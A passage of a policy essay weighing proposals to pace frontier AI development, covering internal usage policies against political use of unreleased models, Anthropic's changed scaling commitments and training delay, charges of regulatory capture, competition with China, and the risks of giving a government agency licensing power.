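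A usage policy could limit political use in ways that a waiting period or a cap could not. For example, it could bar the government relations team from using any model that the public cannot use, or require someone outside the team to review each project that uses one. Staff would know what was forbidden, so they could report a breach more easily. The policy would not slow research, so a company could adopt it without falling behind its rivals.

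Stix and colleagues propose that two bodies inside the company handle enforcement. A technical team would monitor staff's daily use of the model, and an oversight board with broader expertise would decide what to permit. The company would also share information about its internal models with selected outsiders, such as government agencies, and prepare emergency plans with governments.

Sharing information with selected officials would protect trade secrets, but voters, legislators and rival companies would still depend on those officials to act. Safeguards inside the company would depend on its leaders, and a chief executive who wanted to use a private model against a regulator could exempt himself or appoint a friendly board. The recommendations would restrain a middle manager much better than a chief executive, unless a law required them and an outside evaluator checked the logs.

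### Promises a company can take back

Voluntary limits can be trusted only so far, because the developer can drop them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a promise to stop training more powerful models if the company's safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer stopped and others didn't, the others would keep building more capable models. Version 3.0 of the policy kept evaluations and public safety roadmaps, according to *The Voluntary Brake*, a newsletter article on the change.

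That argument may well be right, but it applies to almost any promise to slow down. A company loses the most by keeping such a promise when its rivals are close and its next model is very valuable, which is also when outsiders most need it to stop. In June, Anthropic called instead for a mechanism that would let all frontier developers slow down together and verify that the others had, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

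The company has still taken steps on its own that slow its capabilities work. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will now wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models. It has postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve their alignment and the security of their parameters. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, including several of the most senior capabilities researchers, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). These steps came weeks after Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

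The training delay will probably slow progress by less than its length suggests, because smaller-scale research continues. In a footnote quoted by Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Amodei says this research will recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Lifland's modelling estimates that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one training run and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a public deception. An evaluator with access to the computing logs could determine whether this happened.

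Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This works against the 14-day wait by lengthening the model access gap. In 2026, the public got new models about two months after staff did, on average. With a gap of that length, a 14-day wait leaves around six weeks in which the company can use the model for research while nobody outside has it. That period grows if the filters take longer to fix. Both decisions may be sensible precautions against misuse and disobedient AI, but together they could still increase the company's private lead.

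### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks calls Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen. He added that the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

The criticism fits some of the principles better than others. Licensed testing and resident evaluators cost a company roughly the same whether it has ten million customers or none, so they could discourage a new competitor from reaching the frontier. A waiting period mostly burdens companies with an exceptionally good private model, so it hinders the leaders rather than protecting them. A law could also exempt small companies, as California's and New York's largely do. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them compliance costs.

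Westover fears a different kind of capture, in which weak safety assessments give companies official approval for continuing as before. This seems at least as likely as the kind Sacks describes, because the companies know far more about their models than any agency does.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks preferred product liability to a system of approvals. Amodei wants both, and says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Liability is a poor tool against private use, because a company that keeps a model to itself has not sold anyone a defective product. A court would also be unlikely to award damages to an advocacy group for being out-argued by a developer.

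### Would delay help China?

The more a rule slows American developers, the more it might help Chinese ones. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best public models by 93 days. If Chinese progress continued unchanged, the two-month delay that Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day wait would close about two-thirds of that gap. The year's delay that Larsen and Dean expect from a cap is almost four times as long as the gap.

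*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) argues that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and fewer American discoveries to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research, especially as AI does more of the research.

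These replies are fairly convincing for a delay of two or three months, but less so for a year, because much of the American advantage depends on export controls continuing to work, and China might pool its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. Amodei accepts part of the objection. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

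### Would domestic rules be enough?

Lifland welcomes most of Amodei's plan but thinks it is far too weak. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States is not many years ahead of China. It therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, the project would have American research resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

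That view depends on how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe, which nobody knows. Preventing a company from outpacing its checks should take less time, at least in principle, because a legislature can forbid lobbyists from using an unreleased model without solving alignment. But two months is short even for that, since SB 53 took 12 months from introduction to taking effect. A delay would help most if lawmakers used it to put into force rules they had already written.

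### Giving the government a licence to grant

An agency that could stop any frontier training run would have great power over the industry. A president who controlled the agency could approve a friendly company's model and hold back a competitor's for political reasons, giving the friendly company a private lead protected by the government. Westover expects favouritism to be a problem even without bad intentions, because safety arguments are complicated and officials have no agreed standard for judging them.

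Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. The Commerce Department's export order of June 2026 restricted Anthropic's models without giving specific details of its concern, which shows why he would ask for such a process. Lifland doubts that any process could avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. He would still give the government the power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

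The measures differ in how much they leave to officials' discretion. A 90-day wait written into a statute would apply equally to every developer, and a cap on research computing could too. Capability thresholds would require a decision about each model. Amodei would let an agency lengthen his proposed waiting period substantially, however, and an administration could use that power against only one company.

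Embedded evaluators raise a similar problem. To detect political misuse, they would need to read the records of a developer's policy team, which would also show them how the company planned to oppose the government. A president could find that information very useful. A law could reduce the danger by having the evaluators report to Congress as well as the executive branch, and by letting a developer challenge an order before a judge who could see the evidence.
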